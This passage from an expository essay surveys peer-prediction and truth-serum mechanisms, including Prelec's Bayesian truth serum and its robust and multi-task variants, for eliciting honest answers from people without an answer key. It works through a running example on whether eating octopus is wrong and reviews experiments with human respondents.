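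With α = 1, the prediction score cancels the second term. Prelec proves that an honest respondent's total score is then the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual make-up, plus the same constant for everyone. In state H, judges who find eating octopus wrong have a total score of +0.131, and the others have −0.524. The gap of 0.655 is log(0.593 / 0.308), where 0.593 and 0.308 are the probabilities the two groups gave to H.

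The truth serum is therefore a proper scoring rule for the respondents' forecasts of what the population is like, which they never state directly. Prelec adds that the scores rank people by the probability they gave to the objectively true answer, but only if the make-up of the population is enough to establish one.

### Where the assumptions give way

Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, point out that several writers had discussed the method without mentioning that it can fail in small groups. In the finite-group version, the organiser compares a judge with the others, leaving out one of them at a time, and adds one to each count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. In a panel of three, that leaves a single report, so the share for "not wrong" must be 33% or 67%, while the matching prediction is 30% or 37%, respectively. "Not wrong" therefore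 always looks surprisingly common, and judges do best to say it whatever they believe. A judge who finds eating octopus wrong expects −0.22 from each comparison if she is honest and +0.24 if she lies.

In the octopus example, she does better by telling the truth only if the panel has at least ten judges. But that threshold depends on the prior, which the organiser does not know, so he cannot tell whether his panel is large enough. Witkowski and Parkes also note that a judge who predicts 0% or 100% can receive an infinitely bad score.

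Under Prelec's method, the organiser doesn't need to know the prior, but the judges must still share it. With these numbers, a judge does best to say "wrong" whenever she gives state H a probability above 44.7%. If private news about the fishing villages lowers her probability for H to 20%, she does best to say "not wrong" even though she finds eating octopus wrong, as she did under the single-peer scheme.

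Suppose a polling company asks about eating octopus every year, and everyone knows that 70% of people condemn it. A judge then learns nothing new about the population from her own reaction. All the judges predict 70%, 70% of them condemn it, and both answers earn an information score of zero. The method works only if people are unsure how common their opinion is, and on the best-known moral controversies they may have seen the polls.

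**Independent draws.** If all the judges have read the same article about octopus intelligence, the organiser loses little, since a population that has read it is just another possible make-up. Problems arise when some judges have read it and know that others haven't. For example, a judge's doubts about the claim might come entirely from an essay she thinks nobody else has seen. Her reaction is no evidence about other people, so she keeps her probability of state H at 50%. That is above the 44.7% threshold, so she does best to answer "wrong", although she doesn't believe it.

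Prelec's theorem also assumes that respondents care only about their scores. An animal-rights campaigner may care more about the published percentage than about a few dollars, so a payment that small is unlikely to change her answer.

*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) objects more generally to assuming that everyone with the same signal reaches the same belief about others, which it calls a common posterior: "we know of no scenario where the common posterior assumption is reasonable". That seems too strong for small factual questions, where people know equally little about each other. The objection is serious for moral questions, since two people who both condemn eating octopus may have very different friends.

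### Variants for small panels and graded answers

Witkowski and Parkes's robust Bayesian truth serum works with as few as three people. Each judge still gives an answer and a prediction. To score a judge's answer, the organiser takes a second judge's prediction and raises it if the first judge said "wrong", or lowers it by the same amount if she said "not wrong". The amount is the largest that keeps both possible results between 0 and 1. The organiser then scores the adjusted prediction against a third judge's answer using the quadratic rule. The first judge also earns an ordinary quadratic score for her own prediction.

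Suppose the second judge finds eating octopus wrong and predicts a 69.8% chance that another judge will say "wrong". The organiser moves this prediction to 100% if the first judge says "wrong" and to 39.6% if she says "not wrong". Knowing the second judge's reaction, the first judge would put the chance that the third says "wrong" at 72.0% if she finds it wrong herself, which is closer to 100%. She would put it at 64.8% if she doesn't, which is closer to 39.6%.

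Under the quadratic rule, whichever of two numbers is closer to a person's belief always has the better expected score (the logarithmic rule lacks this property). The same comparison favours honesty when the second judge does not find eating octopus wrong, so the first judge never needs to know which case she is in. On a scale from 0 to 1, honesty raises the expected score by 0.028 for a judge who finds it wrong and by 0.058 for one who doesn't.

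The robust version never charges anyone money, and its payments stay finite whatever people predict. Its main limitation is that it handles only yes-or-no signals, and its judges must still share a prior. Witkowski and Parkes have developed a method that drops the shared prior, but it has to question people both before and after they receive their signals. They note that this rules out opinion polls, because respondents already have their opinions. The same problem would rule out most moral claims.

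*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extends the small-group method to more than two answers. A judge gets an information score only if her answer matches her peer's, and the score is one divided by the share the peer predicted for that answer. An honest peer who says "wrong" predicted 69.8% for that answer, so matching her scores 1.43. One who says "not wrong" predicted 37.3% for it, so matching her scores 2.68. Every honest judge then expects a score of exactly 1. A judge who finds eating octopus wrong but says "not wrong" expects 0.302 × 2.68 = 0.81, and one who doesn't find it wrong but says "wrong" expects 0.90.

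This works if the people who hold an answer give it a higher probability than everyone else does. Radanovic and Faltings call this the self-predicting condition. In their example, restaurant customers report how fast the service was. Someone who waited a long time may still think that most people were served quickly, but she thinks slow service more likely than the quickly served customers do. They also prove that some such condition is unavoidable, because with three or more answers, no method that simply adds an answer score to a prediction score can make honesty an equilibrium for all possible beliefs.

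The condition can easily fail when the answers are levels of moral confidence. Suppose the average judge is 70% sure that eating octopus is wrong, and each judge expects the others to cluster halfway between her own figure and 70%. A judge at 60% then expects a cluster around 65%, and a judge at 50% expects one around 60%. The judge at 50% thinks 60% is a more likely answer than the judge at 60% does, so she gains by reporting 60% instead of 50%. *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014) removes the condition and allows small groups and continuous signals. But respondents must still report both signals and predictions, and Witkowski and Parkes warn that predicting becomes harder as the number of possible answers grows.

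### Variants that change the second question

The peer truth serum does not ask judges to predict how the crowd will divide, a task most people find tiresome. The organiser publishes a starting estimate of how common each answer is. When a judge's answer matches her peer's, the organiser pays her one divided by the published share of that answer. If the published share for "wrong" is 67.5%, a match on "wrong" pays 1.48 and a match on "not wrong" pays 3.08. A judge then does best to say "wrong" if she thinks her peer is more than 67.5% likely to say it.

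Judges may update their beliefs differently, as long as each starts from the published figure and raises the estimate for their own answer by the largest factor. This is a milder assumption than Prelec's, and *Peer Truth Serum* reports that it was workable in community sensing, where volunteers measure things like air pollution. But the organiser again needs a prior, and a judge who thinks the published figure is badly wrong has a reason to lie. Judges also earn more if they all say "not wrong" regardless of what they believe, because each then collects 3.08 every time, while honest judges average about 1.07.

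Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, keep a second task but make the payment easier to explain. In the main version, judges predict other people's answers. A judge's pay depends partly on the accuracy of her own prediction and partly on the accuracy of predictions by people who gave the same answer as her. A judge who finds eating octopus wrong believes 69.8% is the right forecast, so she wants to be in the group whose members made it. If the organiser uses the Brier loss, her expected loss from joining the wrong group is 0.005, the same as in Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's scheme, but here the judges supply the forecasts themselves.

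*Honesty via Choice-Matching* (2017), a Tinbergen Institute talk announcement, states that the method works only if people with the same honest answer hold similar enough beliefs about the other respondents. Someone who condemns eating octopus but thinks the people who eat it understand public opinion better would want to join their group instead of answering honestly.

The second task can also be a personal choice. An organiser might offer each judge a meal and base part of her payment on what people who gave the same answer chose. Someone who can't stand the thought of eating octopus would then have a reason to side with those who condemn it. But this ties the answer to what a person wants for herself, which may not reflect her moral opinion, since many people eat things they believe they shouldn't.

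Baillon replaces the prediction question with a market. The organiser creates an asset whose value is the share of people who say "wrong". People who say "wrong" may only buy the asset, and they state the highest price they would pay. People who say "not wrong" may only sell it, and they state the lowest price they would accept. A computer then draws a price at random. A buyer trades if the price lies between the sellers' average asking price and her own bid, and a seller trades if it lies between her own asking price and the buyers' average bid.

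In the octopus panel, honest buyers bid 69.8 cents for an asset worth up to a dollar, and honest sellers ask for 62.7 cents. If a judge thinks eating octopus is wrong but says it isn't, she becomes a seller of an asset she values at 69.8 cents, and she can't expect a profit at any price where she could trade. She does best to say "wrong" and be a buyer. Her expected profit is only about a quarter of a cent, because the random price falls between the bid and the ask about 7% of the time. The asset would have to be worth up to about $400 for her to expect a dollar.

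Baillon proves that honest answers remain the best strategy in the market even when some answers are mistaken, as long as people who find the claim wrong are more likely to say so than people who don't. The organiser could even replace half of the answers with random ones, so that nobody could know for certain what a particular judge had said. That might help with moral views that people are embarrassed to admit. People earn nothing by all giving the same answer, since a market with only buyers or only sellers has no trades. The market needs only four participants but, like the robust truth serum, works only for yes-or-no questions.

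Baillon argues that its main advantage is that people can understand it. Most earlier studies that used the truth serum never explained the formula to respondents.

### When everyone reports the opposite

Suppose the whole octopus panel agrees to swap the two answers. A judge who finds eating octopus wrong says "not wrong" and predicts that 69.8% of the others will say "not wrong". In state H, 80% of the panel says "not wrong" against a collective prediction of 68.3%, so the information score is +0.158. Every number in the table stays the same with the labels exchanged. Under Prelec's theorem, the truthful equilibrium is the only strict one except for relabelled versions of it, such as this one.

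Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no method can reliably make honesty pay more than relabelling if the organiser does not know the prior. A panel that mostly condemns eating octopus but swaps its answers submits the same reports as an honest panel that mostly accepts it, so any payment rule must pay both panels the same. A rule that paid more for honesty when most of the panel condemned eating octopus would therefore pay more for swapping when most accepted it.

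At best, a method can make honesty tie with relabelling and beat everything else. Kong and Schoenebeck's Disagreement Mechanism comes close. It pays each person for agreeing with others who claim the same signal, and pays the group for disagreement between people who claim different signals. Conspirators who know each other's strategies each earn more by agreeing, which lowers the group's payment. Honesty therefore pays strictly more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except the relabelled ones.

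In practice, relabelling is probably a minor worry when judges answer separately. Baillon observes that it goes against ordinary language, and Kong and Schoenebeck call it risky because it needs extreme coordination. A judge who finds eating octopus wrong and swaps her answer while the rest of the panel answers honestly expects to lose 0.16.

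## Tests of the Bayesian truth serum with people

Prelec's theorem assumes that people reason by Bayes' rule and care only about their scores. To test whether real people answer more honestly under the truth serum, experimenters need a way to recognise honest answers. The most convincing experiments therefore use questions where the experimenters know what honest answers would look like, at least on average. They don't know this for moral claims such as "eating octopus is wrong".

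Experimenters typically tell respondents, without explaining the formula, that MIT researchers invented a method for detecting truthful answers, that the journal *Science* published it, and that the highest scorers will get a bonus. These experiments therefore test the announcement as well as the formula.

### Recognising things that do not exist

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people which names and terms they recognised from a list that included fakes. In the first experiment, 133 people on two university campuses were shown 72 items, 24 of them invented, from fields like art, philosophy and the life sciences. They also predicted how many others would claim to recognise each item. In the truth serum group, the top third of scorers earned $25. In the control group, the experimenters simply asked for honest answers, and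 a random third earned $25. Some people in each group could also earn 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

| | Control | Control, paid per claim | Truth serum | Truth serum, paid per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real items "recognised" | 58% | 71% | 57% | 57% |
| Invented items "recognised" | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |

The truth serum reduced false claims by 6 points when people were not paid to exaggerate and by 28 points when they were. Weaver and Prelec had chosen stakes that would outweigh the payment for exaggerating. Claiming every item would have earned a typical person about $4 more, while a one-in-three chance of $25 is worth $8.33 on average, so anyone who believed the announcement had a good reason to be honest.

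They also calculated how the formula would have scored answers in each group. In the truth serum group, claiming to recognise an invented item scored badly. But in the control group paid per claim, it would have earned an average information score of +0.23, against +0.08 for the honest answer. The formula favours answers that are more common than people predicted, so a false claim can score well if enough people make it.

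In the second experiment, run online with 117 undergraduates, people were paid according to their scores and shown after each item what each answer was worth. False claims fell from 24% to 13%. Among people who could also earn 25 cents per claim, they fell from 55% to 16%, and those under the truth serum became more honest as the survey went on. The truth serum did little about sincere mistakes, as 43% of the group paid only by score claimed to recognise the non-existent film *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*. It may also have made some people too cautious, since recognition of Vicente Fox, a real former president of Mexico, fell by 19 points.

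Weaver and Prelec then compared the truth serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. Both groups could earn 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognise. The 70 participants claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items under oath and 21% under the truth serum. No group had neither the oath nor the truth serum, so the experiment cannot show whether the oath had any effect.

Their last experiment was about a public good. Participants voted on whether everyone in their group should donate $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, an American government agency that funds arts projects. When the vote was binding, 44% were in favour, compared with 76% when it was hypothetical. When it was hypothetical but the truth serum applied, 47% were in favour, or 50% if people had practised on the recognition task first. These percentages are rough, since there were only 114 participants across the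 four groups, but this is the closest the truth serum comes to correcting people's tendency to overstate their moral commitments. The experiment could show this only because there was a binding vote to compare with, and an opinion such as "eating octopus is wrong" has no binding version.

### Coins, dice and confessions

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, used much larger samples, recruited on Mechanical Turk. They asked people to flip a coin five times in private and report the results, and paid them one cent for each head they reported. Individual lies can't be detected in this task, but honest reports from a large group should be about half tails. The 2,032 people in the control group reported 43% tails. The 1,822 people in the truth serum group, who were promised 50 cents if they scored in the top third,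 reported 47%.

The dice version worked the same way, with a cent per pip, and included a group that could see the current score of each answer while choosing. Both truth serum groups reported more believable rolls than the control group, though all three still reported too many high numbers. Showing the scores did not significantly change the distribution of reported rolls.

This improvement probably came from telling people that an algorithm was checking their answers, rather than from the formula itself. One person's coin flip gives no information about other people's flips, so if everyone were honest, both answers would have an information score of about zero. The same would be true of a moral controversy whose polls everyone has seen. In theory, the truth serum therefore gives an honest person no reason to prefer the truth here, while the extra cent rewards her for saying "heads".

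When researchers ask sensitive questions about people's pasts, they usually have no known distribution to compare the answers with. Prelec and two colleagues e-mailed a survey of this kind to 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities, asking whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices. About 2,155 responded. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not pay people individually, so they offered to donate to a charity of each respondent's choice. In one group, the size of the donation depended on the respondent's truth serum score. Both groups predicted how many of their colleagues had engaged in each practice.

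| Admitted practice | Control | Truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping data collection early because the desired result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Reporting an unexpected finding as predicted from the start | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Only the first two differences in the table are statistically clear after allowing for the ten comparisons. Admissions rose most for the practices that respondents found hardest to defend, as one would expect if people had been hiding them. That pattern depends heavily on the few respondents who admitted to falsifying data, and it is not statistically significant without them.

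It is reasonable to treat a higher rate as more honest here, since few people would confess to fraud they hadn't committed. With moral opinions, neither direction of change is clearly the more honest one. If more people said under the truth serum that eating octopus is wrong, they might be admitting an unfashionable view or claiming a fashionable one they don't hold.

### Pasta, torture and the meaning of truth

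Researchers in Italy applied the truth serum to goods with moral attributes. They interviewed 800 customers of an organic store chain in Rome, Milan and Palermo, who chose between types of pasta that differed in features such as whether producers got a fair price and whether workers were treated responsibly. The customers also predicted what other customers would choose. One group had no incentive, another could win €30 store coupons for accurate predictions, and a third could win them under the truth serum.

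People's own choices implied that they would pay more for these attributes than their predictions implied others would, which suggests that some were trying to look good. The truth serum did not significantly change the average amount, which would in any case show only what people will pay for, but it did make the responses more accurate in the researchers' analysis.

Schoenegger (2021), in *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge*, went further and recommended the truth serum for most of experimental philosophy, the field that surveys people about philosophical cases. Many participants in these surveys earn money by completing as many as possible, so they earn more by skimming a careful description of a moral dilemma and clicking any answer. Paying for correct answers would fix this, but there are no agreed answers to check responses against. By calling the answers "subjective",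 Schoenegger means only that experts have reached no consensus on questions such as how to identify the good, not that there is no right answer.

The paper includes a test with 402 participants and seven statements from published studies. The truth serum group's answers differed significantly from the control group's on the four statements about know-how, freedom of choice, the nature of truth, and determinism, but not on the three about modesty, moral responsibility, and whether torture is morally permissible. Schoenegger warns against reading anything into which topics showed a difference, because the experiment was not designed to compare them.

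The truth serum group's answers also moved in different directions, towards the middle of the scale on some statements and towards the ends on others. The main statistical test treated the control group's answers as an exact benchmark, although they were a sample too. A test that allowed for this found differences on only two statements, and a third kind of test found none.

Schoenegger and Verheyen then repeated the experiment with 706 people in Britain, whom they randomly assigned to four groups. Their paper, *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, is a registered report, which means reviewers approved the design and analysis before the researchers collected any data.

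- The control group received a flat £1.15.
- The extra-money group heard that the researchers would rank answers by "quality" and pay £1 more to the top third.
- The prediction group received no bonus but predicted other people's answers to each statement while giving their own.
- The truth serum group did the same predictions, read the usual announcement, and could earn the £1 bonus.

The control and extra-money groups also made predictions, but only after answering all the statements, so that everybody spent about the same time on the survey and these predictions could not affect the answers.

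None of the seven statements showed a significant difference between the truth serum and control groups. The statement on modesty came closest, with a p-value of 0.007006 against a threshold of 0.007. Schoenegger and Verheyen called this a failed replication, as they had committed in advance to do. Their sample was too small to detect subtle effects, so they did not conclude that the truth serum has no effect, and they left open whether researchers should use it. Neither the original experiment nor the repeat found that the truth serum made a difference to answers about the permissibility of torture, the closest of the seven statements to a moral claim like the one about octopus.

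### Does truth pay?

Neville and Williams (2025, *Does Truth Pay?*) ran another registered report, using statements that many people might be embarrassed to agree with. They took ten from published questionnaires about social hierarchy, sexism and attitudes to older people, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups" and "Doctors spend too much time treating sickly older people". Participants rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5, and the researchers added up the ratings, reversing the one statement worded the other way. They expected the truth serum to raise the total because people would stop hiding their less respectable opinions.

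The study recruited 877 participants from six English-speaking countries through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. They answered the survey in two parts, about two days apart, and received £1 for completing both. After each statement, participants in all three groups predicted how others would answer.

The 289 people in the first group read the usual announcement about MIT and *Science*. After each part, the researchers ranked them by truth serum score and awarded 50p to the top half, but paid the bonuses only at the end. The 293 people in the second group were treated the same way, except that they received any bonus from the first part before starting the second. Some earlier researchers had blamed weak results on participants who didn't believe in the method or didn't expect to be paid, and an interim payment might convince them. The remaining 295 people received the regular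 £1 and were told nothing about the truth serum.

| Group | People | Average total (possible range 10 to 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth serum | 289 | 23.1 |
| Truth serum with interim payment | 293 | 22.9 |
| Regular incentive | 295 | 25.0 |

People under the truth serum agreed less with the undesirable statements. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.49), which is fairly small but unlikely to be due to chance. Neville and Williams had registered a one-sided test for an increase, so their formal result was that the data did not support their hypothesis. An additional analysis that allowed for an effect in either direction found very strong evidence of a difference. The interim payment had no detectable effect, as the two truth serum groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations.

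The gap came mostly from four of the ten statements, which showed clear differences between the groups. The truth serum groups gave more respectable answers on three of them, about men's chances in the job market, doctors and the old, and the productivity of the young. But on the fourth, that men are not particularly discriminated against, their answers differed in the direction the researchers had predicted.

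Neville and Williams suggest two explanations. The announcement may have reminded people that researchers would be scrutinising their answers, so they tried harder to look good. Or they may have become more honest, and the honest answers happened to be the respectable ones. For example, a young and well-educated sample might agree without much thought that the young are more productive, but reject the idea after considering it. If so, people under the truth serum should have taken longer, but only one of the two groups did, and only in the first part of the survey.

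They conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on the truth serum in practice until somebody finds the conditions in which it works. That seems right for surveys of attitudes. The two explanations also illustrate the problem with testing it on moral claims. An experiment with nearly 900 people found a real shift in their answers, but nobody can tell whether the answers became more honest or less honest.

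### The bonus, the announcement and the predictions

A group under the truth serum usually differs from an ordinary survey group in three ways. Its members can earn more money, have been told that honest answers earn more, and have had to think about what other people will say. Any of these differences could change their answers even if the formula had no effect. The table shows which of them each comparison does not rule out.

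| Experiment | Extra money in the comparison group? | Predictions in the comparison group? | Possible causes of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec, first experiment | Yes, by lottery | Yes | Announcement, and pay that depends on answers |
| Survey of psychologists | Charity donation in both groups | Yes | Announcement, and a donation that depends on answers |
| Frank and colleagues, coin flips | No | Yes, after the flips | Announcement and bonus |
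| Schoenegger | No | No | Announcement, bonus and predictions |
| Schoenegger and Verheyen, prediction group | No | Yes | Announcement and bonus |
| Schoenegger and Verheyen, extra-money group | Yes, for "quality" | Yes, after all answers | Announcement about truth, and timing of predictions |
| Neville and Williams | No | Yes | Announcement and bonus |

The money alone is the least likely explanation. Schoenegger reports that Frank and colleagues raised the control group's pay to match what people could expect under the truth serum, and honesty did not improve. Schoenegger and Verheyen's extra-money group did not differ significantly from their control group on any statement.

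Predicting other people's answers may slightly change a person's own. When Schoenegger and Verheyen compared their prediction group with the control group, they found a significant difference on one statement out of seven, the one about the nature of truth. They had not planned this comparison in advance, and the difference disappeared in the more cautious test. An effect is still plausible, because someone who has just estimated how many people think torture is permissible may see her own view differently. In the octopus example, a judge might wonder why so many people disagree with her. That could improve her judgment or make her conform, and either way the organiser would no longer be collecting the reaction she had before making the prediction.

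The hardest effects to separate are those of telling people that honesty pays and actually paying them for it. The cleanest design would have one group that hears the announcement but gets no bonus, and another that is paid by score without hearing the announcement. None of these experiments has both groups. Weaver and Prelec came closest to the second with 27 people who saw only that each answer earned or lost money. These participants didn't make predictions, and their payments were based on scores from the previous experiment. Overall, they claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 13% for people who had heard the announcement. But they improved as they went along, and by the last quarter of the survey they did at least as well as the people who had heard it.

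So people can learn from the payments without any announcement. They learn to give the answers that pay, and because the items were invented, the experimenter could check that these were the honest answers. A group of 27 people without its own control group is also thin evidence. Someone answering a single moral question, or a few unrelated ones, would have no time to learn from payments, so her honesty would depend on whether she believed the announcement.

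### Picking the surprisingly popular answer

An organiser can also use the comparison between actual and predicted answers to choose the group's answer, rather than to pay individuals. Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed this in 2017 as the "surprisingly popular" rule.

1. Each person answers the question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer.
2. The organiser averages the predictions for each answer.
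3. He selects the answer whose actual share exceeds its average prediction by the most, even if only a minority chose it.

The standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't (the capital is Harrisburg), but many people think it is because it's the city they have heard of. Suppose that 90% of people would say yes if it were the capital and that 60% say yes given that it isn't, and that respondents start out thinking it twice as likely to be the capital as not. By Bayes' rule, a person who answers yes expects 82.5% of the others to agree with her, while a person who answers no expects 70% of them to say yes. The average prediction is

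0.6 × 82.5% + 0.4 × 70% = 77.5%

Only 60% say yes, and the 40% who say no exceed the predicted 22.5%. This makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer, which is correct, whereas a majority vote would have chosen "yes".

This happens because nobody is certain which of the two situations is real, so everyone's prediction lies between 60% and 90%. The average prediction is therefore too high if the true figure is 60% and too low if it is 90%. As long as an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false, the correct answer will always get more votes than people predicted. This argument assumes that respondents answer honestly and know roughly how people would vote in each situation.

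On questions with known answers, such as state capitals and general knowledge, Prelec, Seung and McCoy found that the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. Later tests have been less encouraging, and in some the rule did no better than a majority vote. It can fail when the people who know the right answer don't realize that others are wrong. Suppose the 40% who know about Harrisburg assume that everyone else knows too, and predict that only 10% will say yes. The average prediction drops to 53.5%, below the actual 60%, so the rule wrongly selects Philadelphia.

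The rule is also fragile when nearly everybody agrees. If 97% of a panel say that torturing a child for fun is wrong, but the panel predicts 99% on average, then "not wrong" is surprisingly popular, because 3% chose it and the average prediction was 1%. A few careless clicks could produce this result.

In the octopus panel, the rule gives "wrong" in state H, where 80% condemn eating octopus and the average prediction is about 68%. In state L, 55% condemn it but the average prediction is about 67%, so the rule gives "not wrong" against the majority. Overruling the majority made sense with Philadelphia because the city's actual status determined whether 60% or 90% would say yes. Doing so here requires assuming that careful judges condemn eating octopus 80% of the time if it is wrong and 55% of the time if it isn't, and that the judges know this. One can estimate such percentages for capitals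 by asking about cities whose status is known, but for moral claims one would first need a set that somebody had already settled.

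## Peer scores across many questions, for probabilities and for written answers

An organiser who asks the same judges many questions can tell careful agreement from a habit of saying "wrong" to everything. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) uses this to build a payment rule that doesn't require the organiser to have a prior or the judges to make predictions.

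### Paying only for unusual agreement

Suppose the organiser has a long list of independent moral questions like the one about octopus. For each act, it is equally likely that 80% or 55% of careful judges find it wrong. Ann and Ben both answer the octopus question. Ann also answers one about keeping bees, which Ben hasn't seen, and Ben answers one about racing greyhounds, which Ann hasn't seen. Each of them gains a point if their octopus answers match, and loses a point if Ann's answer about bees matches Ben's answer about greyhounds.

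If both are honest, they match on octopus with probability

½ × (0.80² + 0.20²) + ½ × (0.55² + 0.45²) = 0.593

and on the unrelated questions with probability

0.675² + 0.325² = 0.561

so each earns about 0.031 on average. If both always say "wrong", they win the point and lose it again every time, which leaves zero. A judge who answers by tossing a coin also averages zero, whatever her peer does.

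Dasgupta and Ghosh score answers so that each one counts equally often as a shared answer and as an unrelated one. A judge's expected score for saying "not wrong" about eating octopus is therefore the chance that a peer says the same about octopus, minus the chance that a peer says it about something else. For a judge who does not find eating octopus wrong, that is 0.373 − 0.325 = +0.048, while saying "wrong" to match the majority would earn her 0.627 − 0.675 = −0.048. A judge who does find it wrong expects +0.023 for saying so and −0.023 for denying it. If an hour's reflection costs a judge a dollar, the best and worst payments must differ by about $64 to make it worthwhile, compared with $240 under the single-question scheme.

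They prove that honest effort is an equilibrium even when judges differ in ability, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher score, provided that the judges cannot tell the questions apart before thinking about them. Judges get the same score if they all report the opposite of what they think, as they did under the truth serum. The proof assumes that every question has a true answer, which diligent judges get right more often than not. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) shows that for yes-or-no answers it is enough for the judges' reactions to be positively correlated, so the method does not depend on moral claims being true or false.

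It does require the share of judges who say "wrong" to vary between questions. The 0.031 is exactly twice the variance of that share. If the same share condemned every act on the list, honest judges would earn nothing, as under the truth serum when everyone has seen the polls.

### More than two answers

Suppose the judges can answer "fine", "a little wrong" or "very wrong". The table, with invented numbers, shows how much more or less often two judges give each pair of answers when they answer the same question than when they answer unrelated ones.

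| | Fine | A little wrong | Very wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | +0.12 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| A little wrong | −0.06 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Very wrong | −0.06 | +0.02 | +0.04 |

If the organiser pays only for exact matches, honest judges earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.20. But if they all say "very wrong" whenever they think "a little wrong", they earn 0.24, because the two answers tend to occur together.

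Shnayder and colleagues' solution, called correlated agreement, treats every pair with a positive number in the table as a match. Honest judges then score 0.24. No strategy scores higher, and answering without looking at the question scores strictly lower. Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee informed truthfulness. Merging the two answers still scores 0.24, though, so a judge who finds eating octopus a little wrong loses nothing by calling it very wrong. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly best against an honest peer if no two answers have the same pattern of plus and minus signs in the table, but here two answers do.

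Shnayder and colleagues prove that for a panel of this form, some dishonest strategy does at least as well as honesty, whatever points the organiser assigns to each pair of answers and even if he knows every number in the table.

They also looked at 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave each other's work, on 104 questions. Paying for exact matches would have been safe on about a third of the questions with three possible grades and on none of those with more. Correlated agreement would have had no such merging problem on about half of the 104. An organiser who doesn't know the signs can estimate them from the reports, but the number of questions the proof requires grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so ten levels of moral confidence would need about 125 times as many questions as a yes or no.

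Kong and Schoenebeck give a more general explanation of why such methods work, which is that they reward the mutual information between two judges' answers. Mutual information measures how much one answer reveals about the other, and a judge cannot increase it by distorting her answer. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes that Kong and Schoenebeck's mechanism handles any finite set of answers, however the judges' answers depend on each other. Correlated agreement is a special case. The absolute values of the entries in the table above sum to 0.48, a version of mutual information based on total variation distance, and the honest score is half of that.

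Yuqing Kong's determinant method, published in 2020, needs only a few questions. The organiser splits the questions two judges share into two batches and counts how often each pair of answers came up in each batch. With two possible answers, the counts for a batch form a two-by-two grid. For each batch, the organiser multiplies the two counts of matching answers and subtracts the product of the two counts of mismatches. Each judge's score is the product of the two batches' results.

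On average, each batch's result is proportional to the determinant of the true probabilities, which is 0.0156 for the octopus panel. Misreporting multiplies this determinant by a factor between −1 and 1. If a judge tosses a coin whenever she doesn't find an act wrong, the factor is one half, and because it applies to both batches, her expected payment falls to a quarter. Honesty therefore never lowers her expected payment, whatever her peers do, as long as everyone treats all the questions alike. Four shared questions are enough for yes-or-no answers, but the payment is then always −1, 0 or 1, and honest judges average only about 0.001.

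### Scoring a probability against an unreliable peer

None of these methods directly scores a probability such as "80% that this is wrong". Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, score it against a peer's yes-or-no answer and then correct for the peer's mistakes. Let e₁ be the chance that the peer says "no" when the claim is true, and e₀ the chance that she says "yes" when it is false. Let L₁ be the speaker's ordinary loss if the claim is true, and L₀ her loss if it is false. Her corrected loss is

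[(1 − e₀)L₁ − e₁L₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the peer says "yes"

[(1 − e₁)L₀ − e₀L₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the peer says "no"

To try this on octopus, we have to assume, as for the surprisingly popular rule, that eating it is wrong in state H and not wrong in state L. Then e₁ is 0.20 and e₀ is 0.55. The Brier losses for a report of 0.8 are again 0.04 and 0.64. The speaker's corrected loss is −0.44 if the peer says "wrong" and 1.96 if the peer says "not wrong". In state H this averages

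0.80 × (−0.44) + 0.20 × 1.96 = 0.04

and in state L

0.55 × (−0.44) + 0.45 × 1.96 = 0.64

which are the losses she would have had if somebody had revealed the truth. Her best report is therefore her real probability. The price is noise, since her two possible losses are now 2.40 apart instead of 0.60. The gap grows as the peer becomes less informative, and when e₀ and e₁ add up to 1 the formula divides by zero.

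The organiser has to find the error rates without an answer key. Liu and Chen give each question to three people, and three frequencies are in principle enough to work out the rates. On a long list of questions like the octopus one, one judge says "wrong" 67.5% of the time, two judges both say it 47.1% of the time, and three all say it 33.9% of the time. Only one mixture of two kinds of act fits all three numbers. Half the acts are condemned by 80% of judges and the other half by 55%.

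The organiser cannot tell from these frequencies which half contains the true claims, because judges who all reported the opposite of what they thought could have produced the same numbers. He therefore needs one bit of prior information, which is whether true or false claims are more common on the whole list. In the octopus example they are equally common, so this information cannot identify the true half. For such a list, Liu and Chen suggest making one kind more common by adding questions with known answers. The organiser could add "torturing a child for fun is wrong" if he was willing to treat its truth as known.

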